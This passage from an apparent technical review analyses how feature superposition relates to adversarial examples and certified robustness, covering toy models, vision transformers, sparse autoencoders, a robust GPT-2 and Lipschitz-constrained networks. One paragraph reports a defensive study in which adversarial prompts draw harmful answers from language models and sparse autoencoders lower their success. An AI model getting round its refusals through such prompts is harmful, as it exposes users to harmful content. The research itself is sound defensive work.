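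After each attack, the researchers added up the groups again. They counted the attack as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing the correct class. With photographs, researchers can only assume that a small change leaves the correct class unchanged.

As described earlier, the best attack on the gap between two classes points along the difference between their rows of G. Stevinson and colleagues compared this direction with the attacks that projected gradient descent found. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. It was zero for random perturbations. They conclude that the attacks exploit interference.

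The similarity alone does not support that conclusion. In a linear network, the gradient of the gap between two scores is the same at every input and points exactly in the predicted direction, so an attack that follows gradients should find this direction whether or not the features overlap (derivation). An independent replication in 2026 supports this. It found the same alignment in networks with one dimension per class, although the attacks on those networks failed to change the prediction.

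The stronger evidence is that the attacks fail without compression. When Stevinson and colleagues set m equal to n, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial example. In another test, they kept one class perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the inputs of the perpendicular class, as the formula predicts.

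They also held m fixed and increased the number of classes. The table gives the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack, in both the final version of the paper and the replication.

| Classes per dimension, n/m | Paper, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Paper, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
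| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls with crowding in every column, but the paper and the replication differ by up to 19 percentage points. The replication trained its networks four times as long and restarted each attack five times. Accuracy also depends on m, even when the number of features per dimension (n/m) is fixed.

Some attacks in the top row succeeded even with one dimension per class, which seems to conflict with the 1,000 failed attempts. These attacks may have succeeded because training makes the directions only nearly perpendicular, or leaves them slightly different in length. The network's boundary between two classes would then be slightly off the true one, and the adversary could exploit inputs close to it (derivation).

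These percentages are empirical robustness, which can be misleading. In the October 2025 version, with four classes in two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 88.1% at an attack size of 0.1 and 99.4% at 0.5. A network's true robust accuracy cannot rise with the attack budget, because a larger budget includes every smaller attack. Perhaps many of the larger attacks also changed the correct class and so did not count.

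### Why attacks transfer

The toy classifier may explain why an attack built for one network often works on another. The best attack depends on the weights only through G, and rotating all the feature directions together leaves G unchanged. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, as Stevinson and colleagues prove.

To test this, they trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions on three kinds of data and measured how similar the overlaps were between training runs. The similarity was 0.23 when the features were independent, 0.47 when they were active in pairs and 0.88 when a cyclic pattern governed which classes were active together. The share of attacks that transferred also rose, at 18%, 32% and 94% respectively. The final version of the paper gives these shares as 5%, 33% and 98%.

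Their explanation is that training arranges features that are often active together so that they interfere little, and that stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements. In the replication, this held only when the network had enough dimensions; with too few, paired features moved towards a shared direction.

### The exact certified radius

Stevinson and colleagues use their formula to construct attacks, but it also gives an exact certificate. If the network predicts class c and the class scores are z_j, the certified radius is

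min over j ≠ c of (z_c − z_j) / ‖W^T (w_c − w_j)‖

This is the gap to each rival divided by the Lipschitz constant of that gap. Because the network is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat, and each ratio is the distance from the input to one of these boundaries. The smallest ratio is the exact distance to the nearest change of prediction (derivation). If inputs must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, the radius is still valid but may be smaller than necessary.

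The radius depends on the weights only through G, but no simple average of the overlaps can replace G. For example, if three classes have one input each and their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, the mean absolute overlap is 1/2. For the input (1, 0, 0), the scores are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the gap is 1.5. The difference between the first two rows of G is (1.5, −1.5, 0), which has length 2.12, so the radius is 1.5/2.12 = 0.71. The correct class changes when the second input becomes as large as the first, which also takes a change of length 0.71, so no correct classifier could be more robust.

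Four classes can also be placed in the plane as two opposite pairs at right angles, which lowers the mean overlap to 1/3. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the scores are 1 for class 1, −1 for its opposite and 0 for the other two. The gap to class 3 is 1 and the difference between the rows, (1, −1, −1, 1), has length 2, so the radius is 0.5. The true boundary is still 0.71 away. The adversary can move the input to just past (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), where the network scores class 3 highest even though class 1 still has clearly the largest input value. If inputs cannot be negative, the shortest attack has length 0.58, still less than 0.71 (derivation).

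The next table adds other arrangements of unit-length directions, with only one class active, at strength 1. The last column uses the standard formula with λ_max as the Lipschitz constant (derivation).

| Arrangement | Mean overlap | Features per dimension | Exact radius | Radius from λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tetrahedron (4 in 3) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
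| Triangle (3 in 2) | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One opposite pair (2 in 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two opposite pairs (4 in 2) | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Pentagon (5 in 2) | 0.56 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Mean overlap does not predict the order of the certified radii. The tetrahedron and the two opposite pairs have the same mean overlap but different radii, and the single opposite pair has the largest mean overlap but is as robust as perpendicular directions. The number of features per dimension and the row length do not determine the radius either, because both are the same for one opposite pair as for two, yet the radii differ.

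All six arrangements are tight frames, and for a tight frame the distance to the boundary with class j is

√( m(1 − G_cj) / (2n) )

when only class c is active at strength 1 (derivation). So, for this kind of input, the radius depends on the number of features per dimension and on the largest signed overlap with a rival. A strongly negative overlap increases the distance to that rival, while a positive one of the same size reduces it.

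### Superposition without adversarial examples

The triangle is as robust as possible for every input. The gap between any two of its scores is 1.5 times the gap between the corresponding inputs, so the network always picks the correct class. The same robustness holds for n classes in n − 1 dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. The network is in superposition but has no adversarial examples (derivation). Superposition is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what Stevinson and colleagues claim.

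The exception is narrow because choosing the largest input requires all the differences between inputs, which span n − 1 dimensions. A linear network with fewer dimensions does not respond to some change that affects the correct class, so it must have some adversarial examples (derivation). Stevinson and colleagues report accuracies on clean data that fit this limit. With two dimensions, accuracy for three classes was 100% at every sparsity level. For four classes, it was 100% on the sparsest data but 67% on dense data, where opposite classes are often active together and cancel. Their sweeps of n/m do not include a case with exactly one more class than dimensions.

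The simplex also works only because this task compares scores with each other and not with a fixed threshold.

### Small radii and adversarial examples without overlap

A network with perpendicular features can still have a small certified radius. Suppose two classes have one input each, with values 1.00 and 0.98, and the network represents them perfectly in perpendicular directions. The certified radius is 0.014, because a change of that length can make the two values equal. Reducing overlap between features cannot increase this radius, because the correct answer changes at that distance (derivation). This is why Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in networks whose certified radii must have been tiny for some inputs.

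Adversarial examples can also exist when features are perpendicular. Suppose the directions are perpendicular but have lengths 1 and 1.2. For the input (1, 0.6), the scores are 1 and 0.864. The certified radius is about 0.08, although the correct class stays the same within 0.28 (derivation). The adversarial examples in this case result from the unequal lengths of the directions.

The October 2025 version of the paper included a test on a more complicated network, but the final version omits this test. Stevinson and colleagues trained the network to add two integers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network received each integer as a list of 113 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the integer's position. Earlier work had shown that such networks convert integers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and use trigonometric identities to add the integers. This one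 used about seven frequencies and represented the sines and cosines in perpendicular directions.

The network was 100% accurate but easy to attack. For the sum 0 + 0, a change of length 0.17 spread over many positions was enough to make it answer wrongly. An attack the researchers built by hand from waves at the network's own frequencies needed a length of 0.22, and a change to a single position needed 0.97. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples do not require superposition.

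That conclusion depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the sines and cosines, they do not overlap. But if each integer is a feature, 113 features share roughly 14 directions, or about eight per dimension. An ordinary input activates only one integer, while the attack activates many slightly, just as an adversary exploits interference in the standard toy model (derivation). The example with unequal lengths is a clearer case of vulnerability without overlap.

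The modular-addition test is also the only one of these experiments to use certified training, which trains a network to pass a robustness proof. The researchers used a form of bound propagation, with changes of up to 0.001 in every position. The table gives the verified accuracy before and after.

| Largest change per position | Ordinary training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 76% | 100% |
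| 0.002 | 0% | 95.7% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 85.3% |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 100%. Larger attacks still worked by disturbing the same frequencies, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that certified training had increased the budget an attack needs without removing the underlying weakness. But a certificate only guarantees a minimum for that budget. The certificates improved a great deal while the network's computation remained fragile in the same way, so a better certificate does not require different features.

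### Unusual combinations and wider layers

An adversary may not need to stay close to any ordinary input. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley looked for combinations of features that never occur in the training data. They reasoned that a network learns to handle only the interference it regularly encounters in training.

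Researchers at the security company NCC Group trained a network on handwritten digits. One branch classified the digits directly from a layer of features. The other first compressed the features into two dimensions and recovered them, as in the standard toy model. Nearly 40 features shared the two dimensions, but accuracy fell only from 95.81% to 94.34%.

The features for the digit 5 lay between those for 0 and 3, so activating the features for 0 and 3 together should resemble activating those for 5. Wilkinson and Anley drew an image by hand to do this, using only black and white pixels. The branch with the bottleneck classified it as a 5, while the other branch favoured 3. The attack needed no gradients or precise control of the pixels, so they expect attacks of this kind to survive real-world conditions better than faint noise does. However, the image has no correct class and is far from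 any ordinary digit. A certificate for an ordinary 0 or 3 would not cover it, so the image does not contradict such a certificate.

They also trained the standard toy model with up to about 1,000 dimensions to see whether such overlaps persist in wider layers. For each feature, they measured how far its closest neighbour was from perpendicular. The average deviation fell to about 8 degrees as the layer grew, then began to rise between 256 and 512 dimensions and reached about 12 degrees. They have no firm explanation for the rise. The corresponding inner products are 0.14 and 0.21, so it would take at least five fully active neighbours at 12 degrees to imitate one fully active feature (derivation).

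For certificates, the number of features matters more than the change in angle. Under the tight-frame formula, raising the largest overlap from 0.14 to 0.21 at fixed n/m reduces the radius by only about 4%. But Wilkinson and Anley found that the number of learned features grew in proportion to the width. In that case, widening the layer reduces neither n/m nor the lower bound on the readouts' average squared Lipschitz constant (derivation).

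## Measurements on trained image and language models

In trained networks, unlike in toy models, researchers can rarely measure the overlap between features directly.

### Class directions in vision transformers

The last layer of a classifier is an exception, because each class has a known weight vector. Stevinson and colleagues used this to extend their toy experiments to photographs. They trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, on three datasets. On a fourth, STL-10, they used a ResNet-50 because there were too few labelled images to train a transformer. They inserted a bottleneck of m numbers just before the class scores, and the ratio of m to the number of classes ranged from 0.2 (five classes per dimension) to 1.0. For each setting, they trained five networks from different random starting points.

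For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two profiles:

r_j = w_j · (w_t − w_s)

a_j = g_j · δ

The first profile uses only the class weights and measures how much class j overlaps with the direction from s to t. In the second, g_j is the gradient of class j's score with respect to the pixels and δ is the attack, so a_j estimates how much the attack raises that score. The researchers correlated the two profiles over all classes except s and t, which they left out because the aim of the attack already fixes the signs of their values. The table gives the mean correlation.

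| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The trend also held for larger attacks, for two other architectures, and in a test without a bottleneck, in which the researchers increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of a CIFAR-10 network's activations from about 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap between classes governs the structure of attacks, and that ordinary regularisation may accidentally create vulnerability.

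### Why the two profiles must agree

Much of this correlation follows from the definitions. The class scores are linear in the bottleneck activations, so g_j = J^T w_j, where J is the Jacobian of those activations with respect to the pixels. The steepest small attack from s to t points along J^T (w_t − w_s). Substituting both into the second profile gives

a_j ∝ w_j^T J J^T (w_t − w_s)

which differs from r_j only by the matrix JJ^T. If the layers before the bottleneck stretch small changes about equally in every bottleneck direction, JJ^T is close to a multiple of the identity. The correlation is then close to 1 for any set of class directions that gives r_j some variation, whether the network is fragile or robust (derivation). An attack that may shift every pixel by up to ε follows the signs of the gradient instead. The same proportionality then holds on average, provided that the gradients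 vary across pixels roughly like Gaussian noise.

The correlation stays high even if the earlier layers stretch the bottleneck directions somewhat unevenly. With ten evenly spaced class directions in a plane and one bottleneck direction stretched twice as much as the other, the correlation for a steepest-ascent attack is still at least 0.72 (derivation). The measured 0.89 on CIFAR-10 is therefore about what would be expected from a gradient attack on any reasonably well-behaved network with a two-dimensional bottleneck.

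The fall to 0.16 has a similar explanation. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the mean absolute overlap on CIFAR-10 was 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a regular simplex, in which every pair of classes overlaps equally. In a simplex, r_j is zero for every class except s and t, so there is no variation to correlate (derivation). With 100 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the mean overlap was 0.06, about six times the simplex value, so the overlaps must still vary from pair to pair. This may be why the correlation stayed at 0.34. The weight-decay results also fit this explanation. Ten classes need nine dimensions to overlap equally, and the correlation rose from 0.40 at ten effective dimensions to 0.68 at nine and 0.79 at eight.

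A correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If J were ten times larger, the correlation would be the same, but the nearest input with a different prediction would be roughly ten times closer. So the overlap between classes can predict the shape of an attack without predicting the size of a safe radius.

### Less overlap, but hardly more robustness

The toy models do suggest how the radius should change. Suppose that an image's bottleneck activations have length ℓ and point along the direction of its own class c, and that the earlier layers stretch every small change in the pixels by a factor s. The distance in pixel space to the boundary with class j is then about

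(ℓ/s) √((1 − G_cj)/2)

For ten evenly spaced directions in a plane, each direction has an overlap of 0.81 with its nearest neighbors, and the distance is 0.31 ℓ/s. For a simplex, the distance is 0.75 ℓ/s. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten should therefore make the radius 2.4 times larger, if ℓ/s stays the same (derivation).

Stevinson and colleagues report the accuracies needed to check this for attacks that shift each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy (derivation).

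| Dimensions per class (CIFAR-10) | Mean overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Overlap fell fivefold, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The most crowded network lost the smallest share of its correctly classified images to the attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy, from 50% to 77%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures are also evidence that overlap between classes predicts robustness poorly. Either ℓ/s got worse as the bottleneck widened, or the attack was strong enough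 to cause most images to be misclassified regardless of overlap.

Certified radii for each image would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not compute them. The head would be easy to certify, since the distance to each decision boundary in the bottleneck space is the score gap divided by ‖w_c − w_j‖. It is hard to bound how much twelve layers of attention can amplify a change in the pixels.

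The pattern of overlaps was similar across networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to most other classes. When the researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, accuracy approached 100%, the classes spread out about evenly and their order became random. They suggest that the pattern reflects which classes are hard for a network to tell apart. If so, confusion between two classes may cause their overlap as well as result from it.

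### SAE error in robust image networks

Class directions describe only the last layer. To study earlier layers, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection against attacks of Euclidean size 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four main stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features. At each sparsity level, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis had first standardised each network's activations, so a simple difference in scale does not explain the result.

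They infer that adversarial training reduced superposition, and write that they have no other hypothesis for what could lower the error. One alternative is that each input activates fewer features. Suppose a layer's features are all perpendicular, so none overlap, and 16 equally strong features are active on each input. An SAE limited to eight active features misses half of the squared length of the activations. If training reduces the number of active features to 12, the SAE misses only a third (derivation), even though the overlap is zero both before and after training.

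The paper gives the widths of ResNet-18's four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, but these are the widths of ResNet-50. ResNet-18's stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Either the description is wrong or the SAEs were trained on a different network. This leaves the dictionary sizes uncertain, because each dictionary was eight times as large as the stage's width.

The second problem concerns a separate experiment, in which Gorton and Lewis counted how many SAE features an attack activates. In September 2025, they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. After the correction, a multi-step attack still raises the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raises it only to 128. The increase is consistent with attacks working through many features at once, but it may also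 occur because attacked images produce activations unlike those the SAE was trained on. The correction does not affect the result on reconstruction error, and neither experiment includes a certificate.

### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs differently and reached a more complicated conclusion. They add up how strongly each SAE feature activates over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives each feature a share p_i. The effective number of features is then

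F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of dimensions m estimates the number of features per dimension.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features in five dimensions. They applied the measure to the models' own weights and then to the activations of SAEs trained on the models, as a real network would require. The results correlated at 0.94. In a second test, the count levelled off as they enlarged the SAE's dictionary, but only if the penalty on total activation was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the SAE kept splitting features into finer ones. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure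 to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

F is not quite the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, as they describe it. In the example with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, F is 2.6, but four independent features need four dimensions to avoid overlap. If F exceeds m, more than m features are in use, so some must overlap. But because the formula contains no angles, the features may be perpendicular or nearly identical when F is below m (derivation).

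### Two regimes of adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues then tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks of increasing size ε. For each network, they fitted the change in F per unit of ε, divided by F without adversarial training. A slope of −2 means that training against attacks of size 0.3 removes 60% of the effective features.

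The slope was positive with two classes, where the count rose to as much as twice its original value, and usually negative with ten, where the count fell by up to 60%. The researchers ranked the tasks in four steps, from two classes to ten, and found that the slope dropped by 0.745 (±0.122) per step. At an attack size of 0.3, the easiest and hardest tasks differ by about 67% of the original count (derivation).

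Width had the opposite effect. In single-layer networks, the slope rose by 0.220 (±0.037) per unit of log width. Networks with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even on the ten-class task. In ResNet-18, the slope rose by 31.0 (±2.0) per log unit, from almost zero at a quarter of the standard width to nearly 80 at double width. A slope of 80 would mean a 25-fold increase at ε = 0.3, the largest attack size given, but the reported increases only go up to fourfold, so the ResNet experiments probably used smaller attacks (derivation). ResNet-18's early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while its late layers gained them.

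Bereska and colleagues call the two outcomes the abundance regime, in which a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, and the scarcity regime, in which a network short of capacity drops some. The toy models in which Elimadi saw features disappear had 100 features in 20 dimensions, so they fit the scarcity regime. Some results fit neither regime. For example, on three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training often increased the number of features, and stronger training then reduced it below its original value.

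This evidence weakens the idea that a network must lose features to become robust. But F counts the features in use and does not measure how much the network can do with them. The study also related F to the strength of adversarial training, not to certified radii.

### How the two proxies can disagree

Gorton and Lewis found what looks like less superposition in every robust network, while Bereska and colleagues found more in some. The two studies used different data and network widths, but their measures could give opposite results even on the same network. Gorton and Lewis's measure, reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity, depends mainly on how many features are active on each input, while Bereska and colleagues' F depends on how many are in use over the whole dataset.

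Suppose a layer with 256 dimensions uses 100 perpendicular features, with 16 active on each input at equal strength, and after adversarial training it uses 200 perpendicular features, with eight active on each input. The share of squared length missed by an SAE limited to eight active features falls from half to zero, which suggests less superposition, but F doubles, which suggests more, even though the features never overlapped (derivation).

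Therefore, neither measure replaces G. One could estimate G from the inner products between dictionary entries, then use it to compute the mutual coherence or the Babel function, though near-duplicate entries would distort the coherence.

### Compressed layers and sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study compressibility, a property of the weights that can be measured without a feature dictionary. A layer is compressible if a few of its neurons, or a few of its singular values, account for most of the size of its weights. Engineers can delete the rest to save computation. Barsbey and colleagues argue that concentrating the weights also creates a few highly sensitive directions.

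For singular values, they prove that

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) (√h / k) ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, h is the width of the layer, and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The k largest singular values make up all but a fraction ε of the total, and β measures how unequal those k are. For a fixed ‖W‖_F, a smaller k allows a larger spectral norm. If a layer has 100 singular values of 1, its spectral norm is 1. Putting the same sum of squares into four equal singular values raises the norm to 5. The bound is exact in the first case but gives 25 in the second, so it can be loose for the most compressible layers (derivation).

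Packing n unit-length feature directions into m dimensions, where m is less than n, makes them overlap and raises the minimum spectral norm to √(n/m). But the spectral norm leaves out a lot. For example, Stevinson and colleagues describe two sets of three class directions in the same plane. In one set, the third class plays no part in the best attack from class 1 to class 2, but in the other it plays a large part.

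Barsbey and colleagues combine the layer bounds into an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a whole network, which a certificate needs. Their bound improves on the product of the layers' norms by including terms that measure how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. Each term is a maximum over every on-off pattern of a layer's ReLUs, and a layer with 100 ReLUs has about 10³⁰ patterns. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining the source of the sensitivity than for certifying a large network. They tested its predictions with attacks and found that compressible networks were more vulnerable, even after adversarial training.

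### A robust language model

Language models can also be used to test whether a network whose activations appear simpler computes in a simpler way. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a billion words and word pieces. One copy trained normally, while others also trained on attacks that slightly moved the vectors representing the words. Attacks raised the prediction error by 0.36 in the attack-trained copy chosen for the main comparison and by 1.64 in the normal copy.

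The robust copy's activations looked simpler. An SAE of the same size and sparsity reconstructed them with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer SAE features were active when the model had to work out which of two people receives something in a sentence. Both copies were more than 99% accurate on this task. The variance of the activations, which can be measured without an SAE, also fell off faster across directions in the robust copy. This could explain the lower SAE error even if features overlap no less, because activations concentrated in fewer directions are easier to reconstruct.

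Elimadi then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between the model's components, that reproduces a given share of the behaviour when all other connections carry values from an altered sentence. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections are needed.

| Share of behaviour reproduced | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal copy | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
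| Robust copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Explaining nearly all of the behaviour took far fewer connections in the robust copy, but explaining it roughly took no fewer. The same pattern appeared with other strengths of adversarial training and with another text collection. Simpler activations therefore do not guarantee a smaller circuit at every level of detail.

The robust copy did worse on a second task, in which the model must continue a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, and the intermediate copies lost more as they became more robust. Elhage and colleagues predicted this kind of loss, but the experiment does not show that reduced overlap caused it. The attacks moved word vectors continuously, which an ordinary user cannot do, and Elimadi computed no certificate for either kind of change.

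### Sparse features as a defence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained simple classifiers on ordinary features from image networks and on two kinds of monosemantic features, in which each neuron or SAE entry responds to one concept. With correct training labels, monosemantic features performed slightly worse. When the researchers replaced 90% of the labels with wrong ones, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 34% with ordinary features, 46% with SAE features and 48% with features from a network trained to have monosemantic neurons. Monosemantic features were also more robust to random noise in the images.

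These gains are in robustness to bad labels and random noise, not to an adversary. Random noise lies mostly outside the direction in which a classifier is most sensitive. For a linear score on an image of 3,072 values, an adversarial perturbation changes the score about 55 times as much as typical random noise of the same length (derivation). A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still have a tiny certified radius.

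In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted pretrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into several open language models, so that later layers received the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. They measured how often adversarial prompts obtained harmful answers that the models should refuse. Attack success rates fell by up to a factor of five, even when the attack took the SAE into account. Attacks prepared on unmodified models transferred less well when the SAE used fewer features. Inserting the SAE at some layers reduced the quality of ordinary answers more than at others.

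An attack's success rate measures empirical robustness, and inserting an SAE can make a certificate worse even if attacks become less successful. Suppose the SAE has 16 unit-length directions per dimension and uses the same directions to read and write features. The product of the spectral norms of its read and write steps is then at least 16. Including this factor in the product bound for the whole network would cut the certified radius to a sixteenth or less (derivation). A local bound could be much better because only a few features are active at a time, but computing it would require proving that no permitted change activates many more.

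The protection may also depend on the kind of attack. In a preliminary test, Stevinson and colleagues passed the activations of attacked photographs through SAEs in an image model. The original model had misclassified all of these photographs. With an SAE in an early or middle layer, the model classified only 1 or 2% of them correctly. With an SAE in the last layer, it classified 11% correctly, but its accuracy on the unaltered photographs fell from 100% to 86%.

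### What clean neurons would imply

Arora and colleagues found that a language model's MLP neurons form a feature basis as sparse as that of SAEs. If each feature also had its own neuron, then within that layer the features would be perpendicular and G would be the identity.

Neurons could come close to this and still have overlapping features. A neuron that represents one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones holds them in opposite directions, with an overlap of −1. This matches the opposite pairs in the toy models, which fit two features per dimension. A neuron that seldom represents two concepts at once may also represent different concepts on different inputs. Superposition relies on this kind of sparsity, which an adversary can try to break by activating the concepts together.

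Even neurons that each have exactly one job can overlap in what they write to the rest of the network. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that all add their output to the same 768 numbers, which gives four output directions per dimension. Reading the neurons' activations back from those numbers with unit-length directions would give an average squared Lipschitz constant of at least 4, before counting the other eleven layers that add to the same numbers (derivation). These shared numbers matter as much as the neurons for a certificate that covers the whole network.

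## Networks trained for certification: what penalties on overlap achieve

None of the image and language models in the previous section had a useful proven Lipschitz constant. Other researchers build the constant into the network, usually by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1. Many of their methods push the columns of each weight matrix towards right angles. The network's features can still interfere with each other, because their directions are generally not those of the columns and can overlap even when the columns are perpendicular.

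### Layers that cannot amplify a change

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint through a penalty in the training loss, a formula that computes the weights, or the optimiser.

With a formula, training adjusts a matrix V freely, and the layer uses weights computed from V that obey the bound whatever V is. Spectral normalisation and AOL, both described earlier, are two such formulas. Others produce an exactly orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. One of them is the block reflector

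Q = I − 2V(V^T V)^(−1) V^T

which reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged. Lai and colleagues used it in 2025 to build a network called BRONet.

Skip connections can raise the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. If a layer adds its input to the output of a block with constant 1, the layer's bound is therefore 2, and the bound for ten such layers is 1,024. The skip layer of Araujo and colleagues keeps the bound at 1 because it uses the same matrix before and after the nonlinearity.

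The activation function matters too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero, which shrinks many distances. MaxMin sorts the numbers in pairs, so that (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), which preserves the vector's length. Brau and colleagues explain that a plain stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value function without shrinking the gradient. Networks with sorting activations can approximate any scalar Lipschitz function, although the proof uses the l∞ distance.

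### Why the product of the layer constants is too large

Prach and Lampert explain why training an ordinary network and then dividing each layer by its spectral norm works badly. The direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network. The scores end up close together, while the product bound stays at 1.

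The loss can be large. Suppose ten large square matrices have independent random entries and are each scaled to spectral norm 1. Each layer then halves the length of a typical vector. Multiplying the layers' norms gives a bound of 1, but by a standard result on products of random matrices, the spectral norm of the whole product is only about 0.005. The bound is therefore about 190 times too large, and the certified radius about 190 times too small (derivation).

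Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they don't stretch any direction more than another. The product of ten orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. If the activations are MaxMin, the Jacobian of the whole stack is orthogonal at almost every input.

The certificates are still somewhat loose. The last layer reduces many numbers to a few scores, and the direction that lowers the margin fastest changes from place to place, so an adversary moving in a straight line cannot lower it at the full rate all the way. Araujo and colleagues attacked their largest CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. At a distance of 1, the network still classified 39.4% of the images correctly, but their corrected certificates cover only 21.5%. At 36/255, or about 0.14, the figures are 70.3% and 64.6%. The comparison is approximate because they ran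 the attacks before correcting the layer.

### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. As Brau and colleagues describe them, they add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) ‖W^T W − I‖_F²

The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the penalty grows when columns overlap or when their lengths differ from one. The sparse-coding classifiers described earlier used the same kind of penalty.

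With the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty alone is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. A singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps (derivation). During training, however, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and running the algorithm to convergence after every update would take too long. The weights end up nearly orthogonal, with no strict bound on the Lipschitz constant.

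Small deviations from orthogonality compound in a deep network. If ‖W^T W − I‖_F is 0.1 in each of 32 layers, each spectral norm can be as large as 1.05 and their product as large as 4.6, which would reduce the certified radius to less than a quarter of its value with exactly orthogonal layers (derivation). One can still certify such a network by computing an upper bound on each spectral norm after training. The proof comes from this calculation, and the penalty helps by making the resulting bound smaller.

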